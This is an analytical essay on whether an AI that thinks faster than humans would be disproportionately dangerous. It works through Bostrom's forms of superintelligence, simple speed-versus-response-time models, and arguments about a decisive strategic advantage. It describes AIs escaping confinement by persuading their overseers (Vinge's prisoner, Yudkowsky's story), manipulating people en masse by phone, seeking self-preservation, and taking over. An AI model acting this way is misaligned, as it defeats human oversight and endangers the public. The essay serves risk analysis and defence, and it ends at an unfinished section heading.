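# Does learning and thinking faster than humans make a hostile AI disproportionately dangerous?

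## What it means to learn faster, and what a decisive advantage is

One of the older reasons for expecting a hostile artificial intelligence to be more dangerous than a human enemy is that it might think and learn many times faster than the people who have to stop it. Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's patient records and has an AI that does a month of human study in an hour. If the hospital's security team meets once a day, the AI gets through two years of study between meetings. A working month is about 160 hours, so the AI is about 160 times faster than a skilled person doing the same mental work. This ratio is the speed factor, k.

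Elapsed time, as measured by a clock, is the same for both sides. If the attack needs a nurse to open a forged email, it has to wait until the nurse does so, whether k is 1 or 160. A step like this, which faster thinking does not shorten, is a bottleneck. For the hospital, the important measure is response time, which is how long the defenders take to detect, understand and stop an attack. A team that meets daily may lose most of a day before its members share what they have found.

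### Four abilities that often pass for one

"Learning faster" can mean several things in the hospital case. The simplest is thinking faster, which means doing the same reasoning in less time. Moving a program to a faster chip only does this, so the program gives the same answers sooner, including the same mistakes.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each observation, game or experiment. A machine can learn a great deal per hour and still have poor sample efficiency, and language models are the usual example. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates that small models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text to become grammatically competent as a child meets by age 13, though the comparison is only illustrative. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) finds that the models are also mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising on reasoning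 tasks. Speed can make up for this as long as data are plentiful. A learner that reads 100,000 times faster than a person and needs 1,000 times as much text still learns 100 times as much per hour. But when observations come in only as fast as nurses answer emails, reading faster doesn't help, and the attacker's rate of learning depends on how much it learns from each reply.

Memory is another separate ability, and it has several parts. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes models that have memorised facts most people never knew and that have a superhuman short-term memory for text. Neither of these abilities includes retaining something new. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems separately on ten such abilities, worth ten points each, with a well-educated adult as the standard. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) gets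 9 for general knowledge, 4 for working memory, 3 for speed and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Its predecessor, GPT-4, also gets 3 for speed, although the total score rose from 27 to 57 between the two. So a system can improve a good deal overall with no change in its speed score. The 3 is not an estimate of k, because the speed tests include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer as well as reading and writing. The scale also stops at the human standard, so it cannot show that a machine reads a thousand times faster than a person.

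The last ability is running many copies that share what each has learned. Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains why digital machines can do this. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Thousands of identical copies can each process a different set of data and work out how their weights should change. Averaging these changes and applying the result to every copy lets each one learn from all of the data, though it read only its own share. The copies must be identical so that a given weight does the same job in every one. When knowledge depends on the quirks of particular hardware, as it does in a brain, a learner can only imitate a teacher's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

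Yoshua Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the same point about bandwidth: computers can exchange trillions of weights, while people exchange a few bits per second through language. At five bits a second, a person would need about 100,000 years to recite a trillion weights of sixteen bits each. That figure is a poor measure of how much faster computers share knowledge, since a sentence can carry an idea that is spread over millions of weights.

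A Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), disputes how far Hinton's picture fits the systems now in use. It points out that language models do most of their learning before release. A deployed chatbot appears to learn because the system stores earlier conversation and feeds it back in, but its weights don't change. The objection is sound for deployed copies, and it fits the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for long-term storage. It does not apply to training, which is where Hinton's abstract places the advantage when it explains how chatbots come to know thousands of times more than any one person. For the hospital's attacker, this means a thousand running copies can pass each other written notes within minutes, but somebody has to train the model again to merge what they have learned into one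 set of weights.

An AI can therefore have any one of the four abilities without the others. A faster chip does not improve sample efficiency, and running a thousand copies of a slow AI does not speed up a problem that one copy has to work through from start to finish.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities differently, into three forms of superintelligence. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, quotes his definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...".

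A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster, according to Pablo's paraphrase of Bostrom's book in *Speed superintelligence*. It might read a thousand-page contract in a minute and find what any good lawyer would find in a week. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, like a thousand lawyers who each read one page and pool their notes. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, such as seeing a consequence of the contract that no human lawyer could work out in any amount of time. Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between people and other animals.

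Speed and numbers are easy to confuse because both raise the amount of work done per day. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from the same reading group, separates them with an example. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. More people help when a task splits into parts, but they then have to spend time communicating. On this reasoning, a fast mind can do anything that a comparable group can do, and at least as well. The summary adds that a group may still have an advantage because its members bring different knowledge and approaches, though one fast system could try different approaches in turn.

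Bostrom also holds that each form could eventually produce the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in "direct reach", the tasks each does well now. If he is right, an AI that began with speed alone might use it to acquire the other two. His claim includes no estimate of how long this would take.

*Superintelligence 5* repeats Bostrom's figures that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These ratios do not determine how large k might become, because they compare components, and a digital mind might need many more elementary steps than a brain for the same thought.

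### Six advantages of digital minds

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power.

- **Input and output speed.** Current language models can take in several books in seconds. With suitable sensors and actuators, a system could deal with the physical world at high bandwidth too.
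- **Internal processing speed.** More computing can make one chain of reasoning run faster, or run more chains side by side. The first corresponds to Bostrom's speed form and the second to his collective form.
- **Working memory and memorisation.** Today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues think the technical ceiling is probably nowhere near.
- **Substrate independence.** An AI could move from one computer to another, perhaps while running, or spread itself over several different machines.
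- **Lossless replication.** A copy carries over the memory state along with the code, so an operator can back up, halt, resume and multiply a system at will. If the hospital's defenders shut down one copy, the attacker loses only what that copy learned since its last backup.
- **High-bandwidth sharing of experience.** This includes Hinton's averaging, for copies that are alike. Other systems can store recorded inputs and outputs, exchange them and train on them.

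When one system shares a recording of its decisions with another, the recording may not be enough for the second system to learn how to make decisions, because it does not show what would have happened if the first had chosen differently. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by N. Lawrence that people build deep models of the world and of each other because their communication bandwidth is so low, and that a machine without this limit may never need such models. They answer that training on human data seems to give machines some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

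The list of six does not include sample efficiency, the ability to learn more from a single observation. The closest item is replaying recorded experience, since a system can go over the same episode many times. But the list covers what improves with more or faster computers, and sample efficiency may depend on a better learning method instead.

Genewein and colleagues include speed in their informal definition of superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must also do the work in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which amounts to doing a research field's decade of work in a year or less.

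The hospital attacker is far below this bar despite its much larger k. Two years of study a day comes to about 730 years in a calendar year, if nothing delays it, while ten thousand experts put in 100,000 working years over a decade. The comparison is rough because a group, unlike a single mind, loses time to coordination. Still, k = 160 applied to one person's abilities produces the equivalent of a very well-read person. Genewein and colleagues note that even a system above the bar would face physical and computational limits.

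### Hostile actors, power and disproportion

None of these abilities is hostile in itself. Bengio calls an AI "superdangerous" if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks and would pose a significant threat to humanity if it had goals that lead to catastrophe. An AI can therefore be superdangerous without having such goals. A hostile actor also has a harmful aim. It can be an AI acting on its own goals or people using an AI to do harm. People using an AI still have to sleep and agree among themselves, so their decisions can become the bottleneck, while an AI acting alone may lack money, legal standing or a way to act physically.

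Bengio keeps these cases apart in a poll he wrote for experts. Let P_A be the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. Given that, P_B is the probability that someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal, and P_C the probability that someone's instructions leave it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself. P_D is the probability that existing defences protect us if either happens. He approximates the risk as

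P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of hostile actor appears, assuming the two are independent. If P_B is 0.3 and P_C is 0.2, it is 0.44. The attacker's speed affects P_D most directly, because defences that rely on people noticing and reacting take time.

The two questions are whether speed gives a hostile actor power over everyone else and whether the harm that actor causes grows more than in proportion to its speed.

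The most extreme kind of advantage is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The definition does not mention speed. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the idea is relative to the holder's situation, so technology sufficient to rule the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner has to be safe from later attack as well. The holder's lead time, meaning how long it stays ahead of rivals with comparable abilities, therefore also matters.

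The American atomic bomb shows how hard it is to apply the concept of a decisive advantage. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a commenter suggested that the Manhattan Project may have given the United States such an advantage in 1945, if it had been willing to strike Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Grace thought the first suggestion plausible, but noted that the United States was a large part of the world to begin with, and that a small group would have found it hard to dominate in the same way.

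To measure disproportion, let H(k) be the expected harm from an actor that works at k times human speed, with its skill, money and numbers unchanged. Harm is proportionate to speed if H(k) = k × H(1), and disproportionate if H(k) is larger. Suppose a gang working at human speed robs two hospitals a month. At k = 10, twenty hospitals a month would be proportionate and two hundred would be disproportionate. Five would mean that most of the extra speed added no harm. Even at two hundred a month, the gang would be far from dominating the world, so the questions of power and disproportion need separate answers.

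The measure is easy to misuse in two ways. First, a gang that acquires an AI usually gains copies, memory and knowledge along with speed, so attributing the whole increase in harm to k overstates the effect of speed. Second, the baseline, H(1), can be close to zero, as it is when defenders always catch a human-speed attacker before any damage is done. A faster attacker who succeeds even occasionally then passes the test, however small the damage. Anyone claiming disproportion therefore has to specify the harm and how quickly the defenders respond.

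## How faster thinking changes what an attacker can do

The hospital attacker's head start is an example of what Anders Sandberg calls time compression in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). He notes that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. Speed matters because it changes the order of some events, so in the hospital the theft might come before the alarm.

### The argument from time compression

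An earlier version of the argument hardly depends on clock speed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Irving John Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The faster each round of design is, the sooner people fall behind. But Good did not think of intelligence as speed alone. In a remark quoted on organism.earth, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination.

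Speed is central to Vinge's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection can test solutions, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can ask "what if" and test solutions in their heads. By his reasoning, a machine that ran the same mental trials much faster would create a comparable gap between itself and people.

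Vinge imagines a prisoner confined to a house, with a narrow data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of its own time the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is 32 seconds for the jailers, long enough for them to read about a paragraph. The prisoner therefore gets hardly any more attempts at persuasion than a slow prisoner would, but it has a year to prepare each one.

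Vinge doubted that speed was the most important difference. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and guessed that it would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. "Strong superhumanity" would require more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

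The dog example is a serious problem for any argument that rests on speed alone, because a mind with no chance of solving a problem still has none after a thousand years of trying. It is less reassuring for the hospital, because humans can already forge emails, find flaws in programs and guess passwords, and an attacker needs no new insight to do these things faster.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the fast thinkers. Stars begin to flicker at one bit a second, and over a month and a half they spell out a grid of about four million bits. A second grid arrives ten years later. The average IQ on this Earth is 140, and its scientists use the years between grids to work out the physics of the world the grids depict. The senders are slow, dim beings who are apparently running our universe as a simulation. Humans study their psychology and, in half an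 hour of alien time, persuade them to grant access to their internet. The humans then send orders to alien laboratories and pay an unwitting alien to mix some vials, and the mixture assembles itself into nanomachines that build better nanomachines. All of this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, a ratio of about 60 billion.

Even in this plot, somebody has to synthesise the proteins and mix the vials at alien speed. The humans use these few slow steps to get tools that work at their own pace, and after that the aliens' slowness no longer holds them back.

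Yudkowsky's stated moral is about learning from data. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. At that limit, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers could pick out one possibility in a million. But reaching the limit would take a mind that could weigh every computable hypothesis, which no physical computer can do. The humans in the story are also both cleverer and faster than the aliens, so we can't infer from it what speed alone would have achieved.

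In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Andrew Critch uses a slow-motion film of a station platform to illustrate the speed gap. He then asks people to picture a year in which AI systems decide and act ten million times faster than humans, who seem as still as plants. That factor seems to come from dividing a processor's billion cycles a second by a neuron's hundred or so firings, so it compares the speeds of components, as Bostrom's similar figure did. Several commenters thought 100 was far more plausible. Another calculated from the frame rates that the film is probably slowed about 26 times. If so, people already look like statues to an AI that is 26 times faster, and Critch could make nearly the same impression without the ten million figure.

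One of the replies compares k = 100 to a war or a commercial rivalry in which one side gets only four days a year, which may be a better picture. It is hard to think of an advantage that would make up for that. But the comparison assumes that the fast side can act on all its extra days, and the main objection to time compression is that the fast side often can't.

### Experiments, deliveries and other people

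Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks people who predict overnight transformation confuse intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his site The Technium, he says "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking hard. That takes experiments, which last days, months or years because cells' metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the things they imitate, but people still have to check them against the real things, which don't speed up. Kelly accepts that AI would speed science up, perhaps significantly, but rejects the idea of instant results.

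In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, looks for a position between Kelly's opponents and people who think intelligence adds little. He finds it implausible that data and social obstacles would leave a large group of brilliant minds with almost nothing to do, and expects "some messy admixture" of the two extremes that varies from task to task. He suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists ask how much one more worker adds to a farm. For example, a second brilliant biologist adds little to a laboratory where everyone is waiting for cells to grow.

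The AIs in his essay work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering excerpts, he expects them to speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. That is an enormous change, but far less than proportional to the amount of thinking.

Genewein and colleagues set out six limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Two of them, fundamental physics and logic, are too remote to hinder a crime such as robbing a hospital, but the other four are more relevant. The physical world runs in real time, so faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment on an organism or a society unless someone can simulate it precisely enough. Manipulating matter uses time, energy and materials. Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement make the world harder to predict and control. And some problems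 are so complex that a faster computer barely helps. For example, each random bit in an encryption key doubles the number of guesses an attacker may need, so seven extra bits more than cancel a hundredfold speed-up.

Complexity limits often describe the worst case, and approximate solutions can do much better in practice. For example, passwords are often easier to guess than the worst case suggests, because few people choose them at random. Genewein and colleagues say that their limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain. Predicting the outcome of a particular attack from these limits is also difficult, and somebody has to go through its steps to see which ones involve waiting.

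Sandberg adds that the wait feels longer to a faster thinker. A robot arm that takes half a second to move keeps a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human (k = 1,000) waiting for the equivalent of more than eight minutes. Fast decisions can also be bad ones when information arrives too slowly. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur war, which had taken place forty years earlier. Traders who made their money by reacting first couldn't take the time to check. An attacker in the same hurry might be easy to fool.

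### Ways around the slow steps

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, answers that people can change the pace of experiments too. They can run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many in parallel, or choose better ones. Suppose a discovery takes a thousand one-week experiments, or 19 years if they are run in sequence. A researcher who could reach the same conclusion with ten experiments would finish in ten weeks. A thousand laboratories could finish in one week, but only if no experiment depended on the result of another. Kelly's case against quick immortality involves many generations of experiments on living organisms, where running experiments in parallel helps least.

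The evidence in *Think Twice* is suggestive at best. Its example of faster research is the Second World War, which in six years produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation ran at three or four times the pre-war rate, a figure it describes as subjective. People didn't think faster during the war, but governments spent more money and put more scientists to work. The example therefore shows that more resources can speed up slow processes. A hostile AI would first have to obtain those resources.

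The essay argues that a little data can reveal a lot, citing a study in which half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They recognised him because they already knew what he looked like. An attacker that has studied a thousand hospitals may likewise learn a lot from one nurse's reply, but it would have no such knowledge to draw on when facing something new.

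Simulation has had at least one striking success since Kelly wrote. The scenario he mocked begins with an AI that solves protein folding in a few hours, and Genewein and colleagues now count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman in that one domain. But AlphaFold still depended on slow experiments, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

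For the hospital, the most important reply to Kelly is that many targets are digital, whereas Kelly's examples come from biology and physics. An attacker can test whether a flaw in the hospital's software is real by installing the same software on another computer and trying it thousands of times an hour, without the hospital noticing. These tests don't have to wait for cells to divide or parcels to arrive. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 OpenAI report in which AI found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system's kernel. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain wider control of it. The same ability helps defenders, but they still have to get the patches installed.

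An AI would still have to wait for people, but it could deal with many of them at once. A commenter under Critch's post imagines a fast AI that holds thousands of phone calls simultaneously, gives each its full attention, and hangs up on anyone who proves hard to persuade. It could earn money and hire staff the same way, which would give it people to do physical work. Another commenter thought this was a real advantage, but that starting a revolution by telephone would still depend too much on human cooperation. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response to Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or circumvent the bottlenecks he describes. Nobody can be confident of that in general, but finding a way around a bottleneck also involves slow steps.

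### Amdahl's law for a single task

Simple models help show how much a slow part of an attack matters. The attacks in the three models below are illustrations and aren't based on measurements.

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a computation that the processors can share. The same arithmetic works for thinking and waiting. Let p be the fraction of a task's time that a person spends thinking, and suppose that greater speed shortens only this part. A task that takes T hours at human speed then takes (1 − p)T + pT/k hours, and dividing T by that gives

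speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If a break-in takes a person 100 hours, 90 spent thinking and 10 waiting for replies, an AI that thinks 100 times faster (k = 100) cuts the thinking to 0.9 hours but still waits 10. It finishes in 10.9 hours, 9.2 times faster than the person. If half of the person's time is waiting, the AI takes 50.5 hours and is only 2.0 times faster.

| Share of the task that is thinking | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Ceiling, however large k is |
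|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If a task involves any waiting, thinking k times faster therefore speeds up the whole task by less than k times, and further increases in k soon add little. When thinking takes 90% of the original time, raising k from 100 to 200 raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 9.6. Halving the waiting while k stays at 100 raises it to 17. A sensible attacker would try to reduce the waiting, as Yudkowsky's humans did.

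The formula also gives an estimate based on Amodei's forecast. If minds 100 times faster speed up biology tenfold, and only speed changes, then about 9% of today's research time must be waiting that nobody can shorten. This estimate is rough because he also assumes millions of copies.

*Superintelligence 6*, another chapter guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives an example relevant to Good's loop of self-improvement. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. That saves 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives only 0.05% sooner. Even instantaneous search would make the staff only 0.5% faster. Good's loop speeds up only when the machine does most of the work of improving itself.

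Amdahl's formula doesn't account for work done while waiting, which is a large omission for crime. While waiting for a nurse at one hospital to answer an email, the attacker can start on the next hospital. If work on other break-ins fills all the waiting time, a person completes one break-in for every 90 hours of thinking, and an AI with k = 100 completes one every 54 minutes. Harm would then be proportionate to speed, because the AI completes 100 times as many break-ins, even though each one goes only 9.2 times faster. Waiting limits the AI again if every break-in depends on the same slow step, such as laundering money through the only accomplice who can do it. The formula also treats p as fixed, although an attacker with more time to think might find a route with fewer slow steps, and it leaves out any attempt to stop the attack.

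### A race against response time

Against an opponent, a response that comes slightly too late can be worthless. Sandberg gives the historical example of an empire that loses a rebellious province if its army takes longer to arrive than the rebels take to dig in. One remedy is to give local governors the power to act at once. More generally, he thinks an organisation is unlikely to cope when it takes longer to notice, understand and react to a challenge than the challenge takes to develop.

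Suppose an attack on the hospital needs 240 hours of human work, all of it thinking, and the defenders need 30 hours from its start to stop it. An AI that thinks k times as fast as a human finishes the attack in 240/k hours. At k = 5 the attack would take 48 hours, so the defenders stop it 18 hours before it would finish. At k = 10 it takes 24 hours, and the attacker has the records 6 hours before the defenders can intervene. At k = 100 it takes 2.4 hours, but the attacker gets the same records as at k = 10.

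The tipping point is k = 240/30 = 8. Doubling the speed from 5 to 10 therefore increases the harm disproportionately, from none to the maximum this target can suffer. A further tenfold increase in speed adds no harm. If the defenders halve their response time to 15 hours, the tipping point rises to 16 and the attacker with k = 10 fails.

Sandberg finds the same kind of jump in engineering. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire the airbag. Dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and faster computing since then has mostly made the decision more sophisticated.

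Bottlenecks make it harder for the attacker to finish before defenders respond. If 20 of the 240 hours are waiting, the attack takes 20 + 220/k hours, and the attacker needs k above 22 to beat a 30-hour response. No speed is enough to beat a 15-hour response. So defenders can gain both by reacting sooner and by adding delays that faster thinking can't shorten, such as a day's wait before anyone can export patient records in bulk.

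The model counts the defenders' response time from the start of the attack, but they may be unable to see much of it. If the attacker can do 200 of the 240 hours of work on a private copy of the software before touching the hospital's systems, only 40 hours are exposed, and the tipping point falls from 8 to 1.3. A human gang could do the same hidden preparation in five weeks. Speed mostly just shortens this stage, so a patient human gang is nearly as dangerous to that one hospital as a faster attacker.

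The model also has only one target. Suppose the first hospital's alarm warns all the others, so that everyone is safe after 30 hours. An attacker with k = 10 then has time for one hospital, while an attacker with k = 100 has time for twelve, one after another. Extra speed that doesn't help against the first hospital still lets the attacker reach more of the others. If each hospital has its own response time, each also has its own tipping point, and total harm rises in many small steps instead of one large one.

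Defenders can use fast machines too, but the model holds their speed fixed. Sandberg notes that if a controller and the thing it controls both speed up, nothing changes. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers that halt trading without waiting for a person to decide. These work when they monitor the right signal, but they can give a false sense of security when trouble takes a form their designers did not foresee. Finding out how long real defenders take requires evidence from attacks on real systems.

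### Lanchester's law and being outnumbered

A fast attacker may also have to fight many opponents at once. During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every fighter can aim at any opponent. Let A fighters who act k times faster face B ordinary ones. Each side loses fighters in proportion to the number of enemies still shooting and the rate at which they shoot, so in suitable units

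dA/dt = −B and dB/dt = −kA.

It follows that kA² − B² stays constant during the battle, which is Lanchester's square law. The two sides are evenly matched when B/A = √k, so acting ten times faster offsets being outnumbered by about 3.2 to 1. A hundred such fighters would beat 300 ordinary ones, with about 32 survivors, but would lose to 330. To offset odds of 10 to 1, they would have to act a hundred times faster.

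Numbers matter so much under this law because each additional fighter adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target. A faster fighter only adds firepower, so one who is ten times as fast can match fewer than ten times as many opponents. Enough extra speed would still turn defeat into victory against an enemy of fixed size. But an AI with ten times the computing power would do better to run ten copies, which could match ten times as many opponents if each copy had its own weapon.

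The square law leaves out surprise, cover, supplies and retreat, and it assumes that everyone can find a target. When both sides fire blindly into an area, Lanchester's linear law applies instead, and acting ten times faster does offset odds of 10 to 1. Neither law accounts for learning during the battle, which might be how a fast thinker would gain most.

Both versions also assume that the fighters act faster, which faster thinking doesn't guarantee. A commenter under Critch's post points out that the energy needed to bring an object up to speed rises with the square of that speed, so a drone that moved 100 times as fast would need at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI that takes over an existing drone can choose its targets sooner, but the drone still can't fly, turn or reload faster than it was built to.

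## When a lead becomes decisive

A fast attacker could rob a dozen hospitals and still be far from ruling the world. To take over, it would have to keep winning after governments, companies and other AI systems had turned against it. Most arguments that this could happen start with a lead in building AI, with weapons coming only later.

### Whether one project could outgrow the rest

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* follows a single AI project through several stages, in a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in a 2014 reply on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The AI first matches one ordinary adult who has today's tools. It then passes "the crossover", after which its own work improves it more than its builders' work does. Eventually it equals the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Bostrom thinks the rise to superintelligence is more likely to take minutes to years than decades. If the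 leading projects haven't joined forces beforehand, he expects one of them to make that rise alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage while doing so. Its rivals would be too late, because he expects the gaps between projects to resemble those between different countries' first nuclear weapons and rockets, which were years or decades long.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the recent version of this argument the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does most AI research, the loop Good described makes even a small lead grow. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons and defences that nobody else can match, and uses them to shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force. The doctrine assumes that the builders can still control their AI by then, but if they can't, the AI has the advantage instead.

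Hanson doubts that a small lead would keep growing. A project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would have to improve its software faster than everyone else put together, and everyone else is already trying. He thinks of intelligence as skill at many mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised modules. A much better all-round innovator would need better versions of thousands of modules, which is more invention than he expects from a project the size of the early nuclear or rocket programmes. He compares the fear of such a project to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and picturing a lone blacksmith who forges an industry and threatens the town with it. If better software helps to write better software, it helps outsiders nearly as much. The project could keep its inventions secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for its growth.

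Part of this is out of date. Hanson thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Developers have also improved language models at many tasks at once by training them on more data with more computing power, without redesigning thousands of modules one by one. But Hanson's point about resources still holds. Companies now spend billions on data centres for the next generation of models, so a leading project depends on chips and electricity supplied by others.

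Nobody knows yet whether a lead in AI would help its holder extend that lead. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that AI already helps with AI research. One of their examples is AlphaEvolve, which combined a language model's proposals with automated testing to improve algorithms, including some for developing AI. This falls well short of showing that each improvement speeds up the next, or that the process could run with little human direction. A shortage of computing power can also delay an experiment, however quickly an AI designed it.

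*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay posted on the EA Forum in 2018, argues that Bostrom's case for a rapid rise is circular. For example, Bostrom imagines an AI that lacks only information and can read all it needs very quickly. According to the essay, this shows how fast a finished design would learn, but not how fast anyone would arrive at that design. The objection is good as long as people do the designing, but it weakens once AI systems do most of it, because their speed then helps determine how fast research goes.

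### How long a lead has to last

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI's rise is more gradual. He is responding to the view that AI will spread as industry did, with rivals trading and stealing technology, staying close behind, and forming coalitions against the leader. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he describes a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A technological gap that once took thirty years to open would then open in three years at the slower rate, or in less than four months at the faster. In the same post, he calls one of his key original arguments "importantly flawed" and offers an improved version, so the original should carry little weight by itself.

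The value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is improving. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, L days behind, and the amount of useful thinking each side's AI can do doubles every d days. The leader can then do 2^(L/d) times as much useful thinking as the rival.

| Time to double | With a 5-day lead | With a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.01 times as much | 1.3 times as much |
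| 120 days | 1.03 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 10 days | 1.4 times as much | 4,096 times as much |

When capacity doubles once a year, a rival four months behind could catch up by buying more computers. When it doubles every ten days, a four-month lead means having several thousand times the rival's capacity, though a five-day lead still means having only about 40% more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, considers it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. His claim depends on the kind of progress shown in the bottom row of the table.

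He also has to assume the rival can't catch up by other means. If spies copy the leader's model, the lead shrinks to the time it takes to steal the files and get them running, however fast progress is. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale thinks a huge lead is less likely with language models than with the AI that early writers imagined. They pictured a program built on logic and search, which could improve itself without lengthy training and might become superintelligent in hours or weeks. Language models need lengthy training, so Pimpale expects them to take months to years at best to become superintelligent, with several projects advancing together.

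For each route to domination, Pimpale asks about the breakout time, which is how long an actor would have to control the AI for the plan to work. Suppose the leader needs 2 days to design a way of disabling its rivals and 60 days to build the equipment. With a lead of five days, the rivals have the same design on day 7, which gives them 55 days to prepare before the leader's equipment is ready. With a lead of 120 days, the leader finishes on day 62, before the rivals have begun. Making the leader's AI ten times faster would cut the design time to about five hours, but the whole plan would still take just over 60 days. A plan that needed only software might succeed with the five-day lead.

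The rivals in this example do nothing until they have caught up, but real rivals could act earlier with weaker tools, for instance by sabotaging the leader's data centres. Pimpale cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that states would have a strong incentive to attack if they believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. So a leader that needs months also has to hide what it is doing for that long, or be able to fight off an attack.

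### Numbers and time instead of genius

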